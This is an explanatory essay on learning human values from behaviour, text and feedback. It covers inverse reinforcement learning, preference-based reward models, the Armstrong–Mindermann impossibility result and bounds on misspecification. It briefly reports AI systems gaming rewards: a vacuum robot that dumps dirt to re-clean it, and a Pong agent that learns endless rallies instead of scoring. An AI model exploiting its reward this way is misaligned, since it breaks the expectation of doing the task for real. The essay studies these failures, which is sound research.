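# Learning human values from behaviour, language and art: where the errors come from

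## What does it mean to learn values from what people do, say and make?

Value learning is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to derive an AI system's goals from evidence about people, instead of having a programmer write them down. The evidence consists of *traces*, which are anything a person leaves behind that may show what they value, such as an action, a click, a sentence, a story or a picture. Developers turn traces into a *specification*, which determines what the system aims at. A specification can be a set of examples, a written document or a *reward function*, which is a rule that gives each situation or outcome a number for how good it is. Given a reward function, reinforcement learning trains the system by trial and error towards the behaviour that earns the highest total.

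Hand-written reward functions work well in games that keep score, but they are harder to write for housework. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple rule that roughly captures the task often produces behaviour that scores well without doing what people want. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. According to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), researchers turned to human behaviour and feedback because reward functions are hard to write by hand.

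A second attraction is that a system that has learned what people are trying to achieve might achieve it better than they do, whereas a system that copies people can at best match them. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* sets out this hope, and adds that machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number. A reader objected in a comment that "learn it from humans" is also an instruction somebody has to write. That person must decide what counts as the human, what to do when the human is inconsistent, and how to interpret the data, and can get each of these wrong just as a programmer can get a reward function wrong. The essay's author largely agreed. Learning from people changes where errors can occur, and most of the research since has been about finding those places.

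### Values, preferences and choices

A *value* is something a person cares about and would stand by on reflection. A *preference* is a comparison, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes as a subjective evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". A *choice* is an act on one occasion, and it depends on the *choice set*, the options the person believed they had.

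The encyclopedia's example of a dinner guest called Erna shows how much choices and preferences can differ. When the fruit basket holds a single apple, Erna politely takes nothing. When it also holds an orange, Erna takes the apple. Anyone who infers preferences from these choices alone must conclude that Erna prefers nothing to an apple and also prefers an apple to nothing. A simpler account is that Erna likes apples and cares about manners both times, and only the available fruit changed.

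Preferences can also differ from values. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, cites the addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it. Sotala also describes a task in which small children point at either a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and receive the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. It would be odd to conclude that they prefer fewer treats. The ambiguity is harder to spot in adults. Someone who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that these two cases look identical in preference data.

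Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept because it ranks two options but carries no information about why. On their account, people construct preferences out of values such as health, honesty or beauty, and a learner that doesn't know the reasons has little basis for judging a new option. Sotala gives a good historical example. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, with no fixed upper limit. After the aeroplane arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision, presumably because landowners lost little by it and travellers gained a lot. A machine that had stored only the old preference, "ownership extends upwards without limit", would have had no grounds for revising it.

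Researchers often skip these distinctions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and 91% did not say whose values they meant. The exact figures are uncertain. The sample came from papers citing four influential works, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so it leaned towards preference-based methods. Pairs of annotators also agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined value. Even after a generous correction for these problems, a large majority of the sample would still lack a definition of values.

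### Five steps from a family to its assistant

A household assistant that orders food, plans weekends and picks bedtime stories could learn a family's values from what they do, the messages they send one another, and the stories the daughter keeps asking for.

The chain starts with the people. The mother cares that everyone eats well and that evenings are calm, and she knows that the assistant learns from her. If she orders salads for a fortnight just to stop it suggesting crisps to the children, she has made a *strategic response*, which is a change in behaviour made because a person knows or suspects that it will train or steer a system.

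The next stage is the trace, where the error is ambiguity. The mother orders pizza on most Thursdays, which could reflect a love of pizza, a dislike of cooking, or a wish for a free hour with the children. If she is after the hour, it is her *terminal goal*, something she wants for its own sake, and the pizza is an *instrumental goal*, something she wants only as a means. Stories are even more ambiguous. The daughter's favourite is about a girl who runs away to live with wolves, but this is weak evidence that the daughter wants to do the same.

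The assistant keeps only a *record*, the part of the trace that it captures as data, such as "one large pizza, Thursday, 18:40". The record doesn't include the oven breaking in March or the phone call in which the grandmother mentioned her flu, although it does include the message that followed, "let's skip Grandma on Sunday". The broken oven and the flu are examples of *hidden context*, circumstances that shaped a choice but are missing from the record of it.

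To turn the record into a specification, the assistant needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's values produce their actions, including their mistakes. If it assumes that people do what they like best, it gives pizza a high score and visits to the grandmother a low one. This error is *misspecification*, a mismatch between what the learner assumes about people and how they behave. A better behavioural model would correct part of the error, but it could not account for the broken oven, because the data doesn't include it.

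In summer, the mother has Thursdays off, the oven works, and the grandmother, who cannot eat cheese, has come to stay. This situation is *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the cases in the training data, but the assistant still orders pizza. Its specification may have predicted every Thursday in spring correctly, so nobody noticed anything wrong.

### Working back from actions

The idea of inferring what people want from their behaviour is older than AI. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 and returned to it in 1948 in a paper that the HET Website lists as "Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference". According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, state the principle that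 a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. Choices can then be tested for consistency, because the same consumer should not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion.

Samuelson's more radical proposal was to define preference by choice and drop all reference to states of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not adopted it, and the example of Erna's apple suggests one reason. A shopper who passes the consistency test has behaved as if maximising some quantity, but the purchases alone don't show whether the shopper would endorse that quantity on reflection.

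Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought a similar idea into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function, while *inverse reinforcement learning* starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell wanted to use the method to teach machines skills by apprenticeship and to find out what a natural system is optimising. They also ran into its main problem, which is that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. To choose among them, they used heuristics that favour the reward function under which the observed behaviour most clearly beats the alternatives.

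Their problem statement takes the observed behaviour to be optimal, and people are not optimal. The usual repair is a behavioural model that AI researchers call noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of action)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the probabilities, we compute the right-hand side for every available action and scale the results so that they add up to one. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose pizza is worth 2 to the mother and cooking 1. If β is 0, she orders pizza 50% of the time. At 1 she orders it 73% of the time, and at 3 about 95%. As β grows without limit, the probability approaches 100%.

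An inverse learner runs the formula in the other direction. It starts with three pizzas for every home-cooked dinner and finds the values that would make that pattern likely. If β is 1, pizza must be worth about 1.1 points more than cooking, but if β is 0.5, the same dinners imply a gap of about 2.2. How much the mother is inferred to like pizza therefore depends on an assumption about her reliability that the learner's designer has to supply.

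Researchers have applied the formula to much more than actions. Jeon and colleagues treat a person who pushes a robot away, or switches it off, as making an implicit choice that gives evidence about reward, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list versions for stated comparisons and for spoken language. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticise the formula. It assumes that people make mistakes at random, and less often when more reward is at stake, but real people make systematic mistakes: they respond to how a question is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge high and low probabilities.

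### Asking which of two is better

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone to demonstrate the behaviour, but people can sometimes recognise behaviour they can't demonstrate. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a one-legged robot, for example, though most people could recognise one. Christiano and colleagues built their 2017 method on this difference. Their system showed a person two clips of a simulated agent, each one or two seconds long, and the person marked one as better, called them equal, or declined to compare. The system used these answers to train a *reward model*, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. Meanwhile, the agent trained to raise the scores the reward model gave it, and produced new clips for people to judge.

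The link between scores and answers is a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the difference is 2, and the model predicts that people will pick A about 88% of the time. Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same 88%, because the probability depends only on the difference, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. The formula is the noisy-rationality formula with two options and β set to 1, so a reward model contains a behavioural model whether or not its builders think of it that way. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, since human raters make mistakes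 even when the difference is obvious.

The results were good for tasks with a visible goal. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour, with the researchers as judges. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and on Qbert the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. The most instructive failure was in Pong, when the team collected all the comparisons at the beginning. The reward model captured only part of the goal, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. These results are strong evidence that comparisons can convey what a backflip looks like, but much weaker evidence about values, because the judges didn't have to reflect on whether they would stand by their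 preferences.

A single score also blends together everything a person cares about. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) instead give each value its own reward and learn, from demonstrations and comparisons, how heavily each agent weighs one value against another. So far they have tested this in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of choosing a route through a road network. A person still has to list the relevant values beforehand.

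### Learning from text

The third way of learning begins with writing. Developers train a language model in two phases. In *pretraining*, the model first learns from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues. *Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), pretraining accounts for the vast majority of a model's training data, but developers typically introduce the assistant's identity and values only in post-training.

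Post-training uses demonstrations of good answers and comparisons, so the kind of reward model just described is part of it. Developers also write documents that state how the model should behave. Edelman and colleagues call this approach "values-as-text". Their examples include Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model using a list of written principles, and OpenAI's Model Spec. They object that such documents rely on the model to interpret words like "harm" and do not define what a value is.

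Pretraining affects a model's values even when nobody intends it to. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) notes that post-training never starts from a blank slate, and that many developers build on published models whose original training data they cannot see or change. If the family's assistant runs on such a model, the writing of many strangers has shaped its behaviour before the mother sends her first message.

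Experiments can test how much of that early influence survives post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave one model extra pretraining text that discusses AI systems in terms of good, aligned behaviour, then put it through the same post-training as an unmodified model. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the first model gave misaligned responses 9% of the time and the unmodified model 34%, so the effect of the pretraining text outlasted post-training in this case. But another model, given extra text about *misaligned* AI, also misbehaved less than the baseline models after post-training, which shows that a model does not simply copy the attitudes in the text it is trained on. The paper suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove.

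## Can behaviour alone show what a person values?

How much the mother seemed to like pizza depended on β, but any β above zero implied that she prefers it to cooking. This is because the noisy-rationality formula assumes that people never pick the worse option more often than the better one. If the learner drops this assumption without replacing it, the dinners don't even show which she prefers.

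### What stays uncertain when the behavioural model is right

Some uncertainty remains even with the right behavioural model, but much of it does little harm. Suppose someone loses at chess nearly every evening. A reward function that gives 100 for a win and 0 for a loss ranks every way of playing in the same order as one that gives 1 and 0, so the choice of scale doesn't affect what would help the player.

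A subtler ambiguity has the name *potential shaping*:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows. E is the average over what might follow, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and Φ is any function that gives each situation a number. For example, Φ could be the player's lead in captured material, reset to zero when the game ends. Without the discount, taking a rook then adds 5 extra points and losing the queen subtracts 9. When the game ends, the deficit of 4 is reset to zero, which adds 4 points. The extra points add up to zero in every game, so both reward functions rank all ways of playing in the same order.

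According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour that follows the standard noisy model identifies rewards only up to this kind of shaping, however much data the learner has. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that behaviour leaves one number per situation undetermined. With ten situations and four actions in each, there are 40 rewards to find, but the behaviour contains only 30 independent numbers, so the other ten have to come from assumptions. This matters more when the environment changes, because the formula depends on where each action used to lead. Cao and colleagues showed that watching the same person in several environments helps, a result summarised in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

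With weaker assumptions about how a person chooses, we can infer less about their values from their behaviour. A chess player who is still improving doesn't follow a fixed formula, so *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a "no-regret" learner, roughly someone whose average shortfall from the best possible play shrinks towards zero. In general, this player's behaviour reveals their favourite move in each position, but not how the other moves compare.

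### A person as a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the learner has to work out the behavioural model too. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function with values between −1 and 1. The *planner* p turns R into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. The person's *policy* π specifies what they would do in every situation, and a pair fits the person if p(R) = π.

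They also assume, in the learner's favour, that it already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing. In the chess player's case, the learner knows the move the player would make in every position. It also knows whether the player would sigh after a defeat, pay for lessons, or say "I was trying to win", since these are behaviour too.

Even so, the learner can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove it, they use a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without an extra assumption.

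Most onlookers would say that the chess player wants to win and plans badly. But someone who wanted to lose, perhaps to please a child, and who was very good at losing, could make the same moves. So could someone with no interest in the result who moved pieces out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann's *degenerate pairs* are extreme versions of such readings, in which the reward attaches to the moves themselves or to nothing at all. Suppose that the player's queen is under attack, and the player leaves it where it is:

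| Reading of the player | Reward for saving the queen | Reward for leaving it | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to win, plans badly | 1 | 0 | Looks for the highest reward but overlooks the attack |
| Wants nothing, follows a habit | 0 | 0 | Makes the usual move whatever the rewards |
| Wants to make exactly these moves, plans perfectly | 0 | 1 | Picks the highest reward |
| Wants to avoid exactly these moves, always does the opposite | 0 | −1 | Picks the lowest reward |

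The queen stays where it is on every row, and the last three rows are the degenerate pairs. A system that only had to predict or copy the player could use any of them. Skalse and Abate likewise note that a learner built for imitation doesn't need the true preferences, but one built to find out what people want does. A chess coach that adopted the habit reading would have no reason to give one piece of advice over another. If it took the player to be a perfect planner, it would conclude that the play needed no improvement. Because the policy covers the player's whole life, an assistant that accepted the "always does the opposite" reading would try to stop the player from doing anything the player normally does, including eating.

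### How much the ambiguity could cost

An assistant might try to play safe by choosing actions that are acceptable whatever the player wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues from 2017 to show how little this can guarantee. They measure the damage by *regret*, the gap between the best total reward anyone could have achieved and the total the assistant's policy does achieve:

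Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

In this formula, π is the assistant's policy, V(π, R) is the total reward it can expect if R is the true reward function, and V\*(R) is the highest total possible. The result is that, for any policy the assistant adopts, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

To see why, let R be the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, and let D be the size of that gap. Under R, the assistant's policy scores some amount x below the best policy. If the true reward function is −R, the order of all policies reverses and the same policy scores D − x below the best. These two regrets add up to D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more. For example, suppose the assistant can help the player either to win or to lose, and the right choice is worth 1 and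 the wrong one −1. If it commits to winning and the player wants to lose, its regret is 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward is 0, so its regret is 1 whichever outcome the player wants. No other policy can guarantee a lower regret.

This bound describes the worst outcome that behaviour fails to rule out, without showing how likely that outcome is. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose that a learner should maximise performance under the least favourable reward function that fits the evidence. This approach is sensible when the candidate reward functions are similar, but when they include both R and −R, even the best cautious policy is still subject to the half-maximal bound.

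### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

"No free lunch" theorems like this one usually matter little in practice. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, yet scientists pick a simple one and it often predicts well. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem for planners and rewards. They measure a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*.

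The degenerate pairs are always close to the simplest explanation available. Running p on R produces the policy for any pair that fits the player, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair is only the policy plus a few lines of code, such as "ignore the rewards and output π", or "give 1 to the move π makes and 0 to the rest, then pick the highest". Suppose the shortest program for the policy takes a million bits, and the code to turn a pair into the policy, or the policy into a degenerate pair, takes a hundred. Then no fitting pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most about 1,000,100.

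The reversed pair is more worrying in practice. It can be built from the correct account of the player, whatever that is, by putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner, so that it plans for the opposite of whatever reward it is given. The minus signs cancel, so the moves stay the same, and the program grows by only a few characters. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to prefer "wants to win" to "wants to lose". A designer would probably notice if a system inferred that the player wanted nothing. The reversed pair would be harder to detect from its predictions, because it contains the same detailed description of the player's weaknesses as the correct one.

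Armstrong and Mindermann give a more natural case of reversal. Alice holds a full house at poker, and only one possible hand would let Bob beat her. Bob has been betting as if he has it. Alice calls. She may want money and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have the winning hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he does. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites. Inspecting Alice's reasoning could show which one she has if it came as a program with clearly named variables, but someone would have to work out what the corresponding parts of a brain represent.

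More elaborate measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the habit reading still does well when running time counts towards complexity, and that the other degenerate pairs do too if the planner can read the program that computes the rewards. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, as some people suggested to them, would exclude all three degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them. One could treat the chess player as acting from habit on weekdays and planning perfectly at weekends, and adjust the split until the planner and the reward were about equally complex.

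Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account most people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to include a mass of detail about human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to get such differences right, whereas the degenerate pairs contain no such detail. However, this shows only that the reasonable account is complex, and human behaviour is complex too. If the player's moves really come from a wish to win and a limited ability to look ahead, the shortest program for the moves might have to represent both, and the reasonable account would then be about as short as any other. Even then, the reversed pair would be only a few characters longer.

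The ambiguity matters for a value learner because it will act on the reward function, and the pairs that fit the behaviour differ in their reward functions. Physics has a similar ambiguity. Any history of the universe can come from sensible laws and starting conditions, or from an absurd "law" that replays a list of events, but the choice between them doesn't matter for predicting that history.

### The choice of description language

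The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the reasonable account of the chess player is the single character 0 and every rival account takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and prove their results about simplicity only for languages in which certain basic operations are short, such as negating a reward function or picking the largest number in a list. They also note that researchers have not settled what makes a language reasonable.

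This makes the theorem conditional, but the condition is mild. In most standard programming languages, picking the largest number takes a short loop and negation takes one character. A language that made "wants to lose" much longer to write than "wants to win" would build in an assumption about chess players that its designer couldn't have derived from their behaviour alone, so the objection doesn't remove the need for such an assumption.

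### Normative assumptions

Few people watching the chess player would seriously consider that the player might be an expert at losing on purpose. People constantly infer each other's motives, and their judgements often match. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to human observers too. They therefore conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*.

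In a forum post, *Normative assumptions regret*, Armstrong defines normative assumptions as those that distinguish between two pairs of planner and reward function that produce the same policy. No observation can do this, so Armstrong regards normative assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward function, not as a way of discovering it. Someone who thinks that a player's wish to win is a plain fact about the player's mind may reject that conclusion, but the designer still has to supply the assumption.

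In the post's example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. They say "I'm happy with my gift" after getting the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" after getting the iPhone. If we assume that expressions of regret are accurate, the person values the sword more, but they may not be rational. They might want the sword, intend to lie about it, and lie so badly that they tell the truth. If the person also tries to get the sword, and the same thing happens in many variations of the experiment, simplicity favours the view that they are rational, because a consistently rational person is easier to describe than one who is rational about some acts and perverse about others.

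However, regret is only sometimes accurate. Armstrong gives the example of someone speaking to a beloved but formal relative who has just given them the present. A rule that covered every such exception would be complicated, and the more complicated the rule, the less an appeal to simplicity helps. Similarly, the chess player's sigh is good evidence of wanting to win only if the player isn't sighing to be polite.

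Widespread agreement makes it plausible that people share such assumptions, but it doesn't make the assumptions correct, and people don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. These disagreements concern difficult or unfamiliar cases, whereas almost everyone would agree about the chess player.

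### How much has to be assumed

The theorem doesn't show that human motives are unknowable. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) rejects that sceptical reading and describes two possibilities. In the optimistic one, a learner needs only a few labelled examples, such as "this is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational". It can then make sense of psychology papers, fiction and the rest of human writing, and work out most of the remaining distinctions for itself. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases share so much machinery in the brain that a few labels can't separate them. Armstrong thinks, for example, that the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices is more like a matter of taste than like racial bias or hindsight bias.

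More text doesn't solve the problem unless the learner already has some way of interpreting it. A learner could treat everything people write, including the sentence "I was trying to win", as another kind of action rather than as information about what they want, as a voter might treat a dishonest politician's speeches. In practice, developers train language models on human judgements as well as human text, so these models are not learning without assumptions. Armstrong offers no test of which possibility is closer to the truth, and the theorem is compatible with both.

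Researchers have found practical ways to supply the missing information. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the behavioural model from cases where the reward is already known. If the chess player has agreed to play for a cash prize, the mistakes show how this player plans, and the learner can then interpret games in which the motive is unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a related use of known rewards. If a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, behaviour can reveal what the server *believes* about the effects of each action. Both methods avoid the theorem by fixing one part of the pair, but they depend on the person pursuing the goal the researcher has written down, which behaviour alone can't confirm.

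Designers also make such assumptions without noticing. Armstrong's post *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* uses the example of identifying clickbait. An engineer who labels a headline as clickbait is judging that readers will click on it but don't really want it, and the readers' behaviour shows only whether they click. Armstrong advises programmers to recognise that they are making assumptions, not approximating objectively true categories.

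### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more hopeful about how much a learner can infer. People care about many things they never have an opportunity to act on. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because the cousin presumably values health and a scorpion threatens it. A learner could use the same reasoning to work out people's attitudes to a new technology or an unprecedented disaster, even though no record of past behaviour could contain those attitudes.

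The proposal is to represent why people value things as well as how much:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

V(o) is the total value of an outcome o, and r(o) is the part that comes from wanting it for its own sake. Each Impact term measures how much o changes the prospects of some other outcome xᵢ that the person cares about. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to Miriam and not having it 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. Her expected loss falls from 2 to 0.8, so being vaccinated is worth 1.2 even if she doesn't want it for its own sake. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing. A learner that recorded only "Miriam likes vaccinations" couldn't predict this, and would have no basis for inferring that she wants to avoid flu.

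This is a good answer to de Font-Reaulx's problem of how to get from known values to unknown ones. It doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, whom the paper doesn't discuss. De Font-Reaulx treats the ambiguity of behaviour as a separate problem, and relies on prior information to reduce it. If Ben takes a tin of anchovies off the shelf, and the learner already knows that he hates anchovies, it can infer that he thought the tin contained tuna. But if the learner got its knowledge of Ben's tastes from his earlier behaviour, that behaviour was ambiguous in the same way.

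If Miriam's values were reversed, flu would be worth +10 to her and being vaccinated −1.2. The formula would still hold, since every term would change sign, and her values would support one another as well as before. If she also chose whatever had the lowest value, she would still get vaccinated. A learner therefore can't tell from the structure of her values which version is right. De Font-Reaulx excludes the reversed version by assuming that people act effectively to achieve what they want, which is a normative assumption, although a very plausible one.

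The argument does strengthen the case for Armstrong's optimistic possibility. Once a learner has good reason to think that Miriam dislikes being ill, it can infer her attitude to vaccines, dirty water and scorpions without a separate assumption about each. How well this works depends on how well the learner knows her beliefs. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do for someone who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it is almost harmless. Someone who knows the risks and smokes anyway could behave the same way, but a helpful assistant would treat the two differently.

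## How much damage does a slightly wrong model of people do?

Designers usually fix the behavioural model in advance, assuming noisy rationality or something close to it. This lets the learner reach an answer, but the assumption is never exactly true. Skalse and Abate argue that no behavioural model will ever fully match real people, except perhaps in very narrow domains. If a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate account of someone's values, misspecification is a manageable problem that shrinks as psychology improves. But if a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred values, the problem may be insurmountable.

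### When a better model gives better answers

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a hopeful answer after a discouraging one. They measured the error in a behavioural model by its *KL divergence* from the person's true behaviour:

KL = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the true probability that the person takes action a, and q(a) is the probability the model predicts. The divergence is 0 when the model is perfect. If the mother orders pizza 73% of the time, the divergence is about 0.002 when the model predicts 70% and about 0.11 when it predicts 50%. Hong and colleagues measured the error in the inferred values as the squared distance between the true and inferred numbers in the reward function.

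Hong and colleagues' discouraging theorem applies when actions vary continuously, such as how hard someone presses a pedal. For any record of actions and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour diverges from the model as little as we like and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the reward inferred for that person is more than half the largest possible. In their example, people choose a point between 0 and 1, and the learner sees one choice, at 1. It infers that the person likes high numbers, but the person might like low numbers and greatly overvalue a tiny region around 1. Because the region is so small, the model is right about nearly everything else the person might do. Hong and colleagues regard such people as contrived, since the quirk has to fall on exactly the actions that were recorded.

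Their hopeful theorem excludes these people by assuming *strong log-concavity*:

E[(θ̃ − θ\*)²] ≤ (2/c) × KL

In this formula, θ\* is the true reward, θ̃ is the inferred one, and E is the average over the records the person might produce. The KL divergence is an average over the situations the person gets into.

Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never cause them to switch to vanilla. When behaviour works like this, the fit to the recorded behaviour rises to a single peak and then falls as the learner tries higher values for chocolate. Without this property, the fit may have two peaks far apart, and a small modelling error could move the learner from one to the other. Strong log-concavity also requires the peak to be sharp, and c measures how sharp it is.

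The bound comes from comparing the true reward with the learner's pick when the record is very long. The learner picks the reward that makes the record least surprising on average, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability. No model can give lower average surprise than the true probabilities do. Under the assumed model, the true reward gives an average surprise above this minimum by exactly the KL divergence, so the learner's pick can lower it by at most that amount. If the true reward is a distance d from the learner's pick, its average surprise is higher than the pick's by at least (c/2) · d². So (c/2) · d² cannot exceed the KL divergence, and rearranging gives the bound.

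The bound is weaker when c is smaller, and c can be very small. With two options and the noisy-rationality formula, c is roughly 0.2 for someone who orders pizza 73% of the time and 0.001 for someone who orders it 99.9% of the time. A divergence of 0.002 then allows an error of about 0.14 points for the first person and 2 points for the second. The condition can also fail outright, as in a grid of nine squares described by Hong and colleagues, where going up is best when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

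They then tested how much error ordinary biases cause. In a simulated grid, a person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3, and the learner had to infer what the goal was worth. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others gave too little weight to the future. In Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from pilots who misjudged their engines. In both settings, small divergences led to small reward errors, which grew less than proportionally as the divergences increased.

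In a test with real people, Hong and colleagues recorded ten players of Lunar Lander and trained a system to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner began with a model of a near-perfect pilot. As the researchers mixed in more of the imitated human behaviour, the error in the inferred position fell.

This is good evidence about Lunar Lander, but the learner already knew that the players wanted to land on a pad and was missing only one number. The model also improved by moving straight towards the behaviour it was supposed to describe, and a psychologist working on a better model can't count on that. The theorem adds little reassurance. Hong and colleagues give a formula for the divergence that a wrong *discount rate* can cause, meaning the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later.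 For discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97 in their grid, the formula allows a divergence of up to 500. Even if c were 1, the theorem would allow a squared error of up to 1,000, although the actual squared error could never exceed 9 because the learner was choosing among values between 1 and 4.

### Which reward functions count as close

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject the squared distance. If we multiply every reward by 100, the distance between the old and new rewards is large, but the reward function still ranks all policies in the same order. If we change 0.01 to −0.01 throughout, the distance is small, but the order reverses. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition. Hong and colleagues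 had already listed several of these points as limitations.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They first remove differences that never affect the ranking of policies, such as scale and potential shaping, and then compare what is left. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means roughly that they are unrelated. If the distance is small, a system that pursues one reward function can't score very badly on the other.

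Their definition of robustness treats a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. Let f be the model the learner assumes and g the way the person really behaves. Then f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if:

1. whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε, so that a learner who sees a person with values R₂ and infers R₁ is nearly right;
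2. whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance is also at most ε, so that the learner would be nearly right if its model were correct;
3. f can produce every policy that g can, so that the learner never sees behaviour its model rules out;
4. f and g differ, since otherwise nothing is misspecified.

The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) classified reward functions only as equivalent or not equivalent. Adding ε makes it possible to ask how large the error is.

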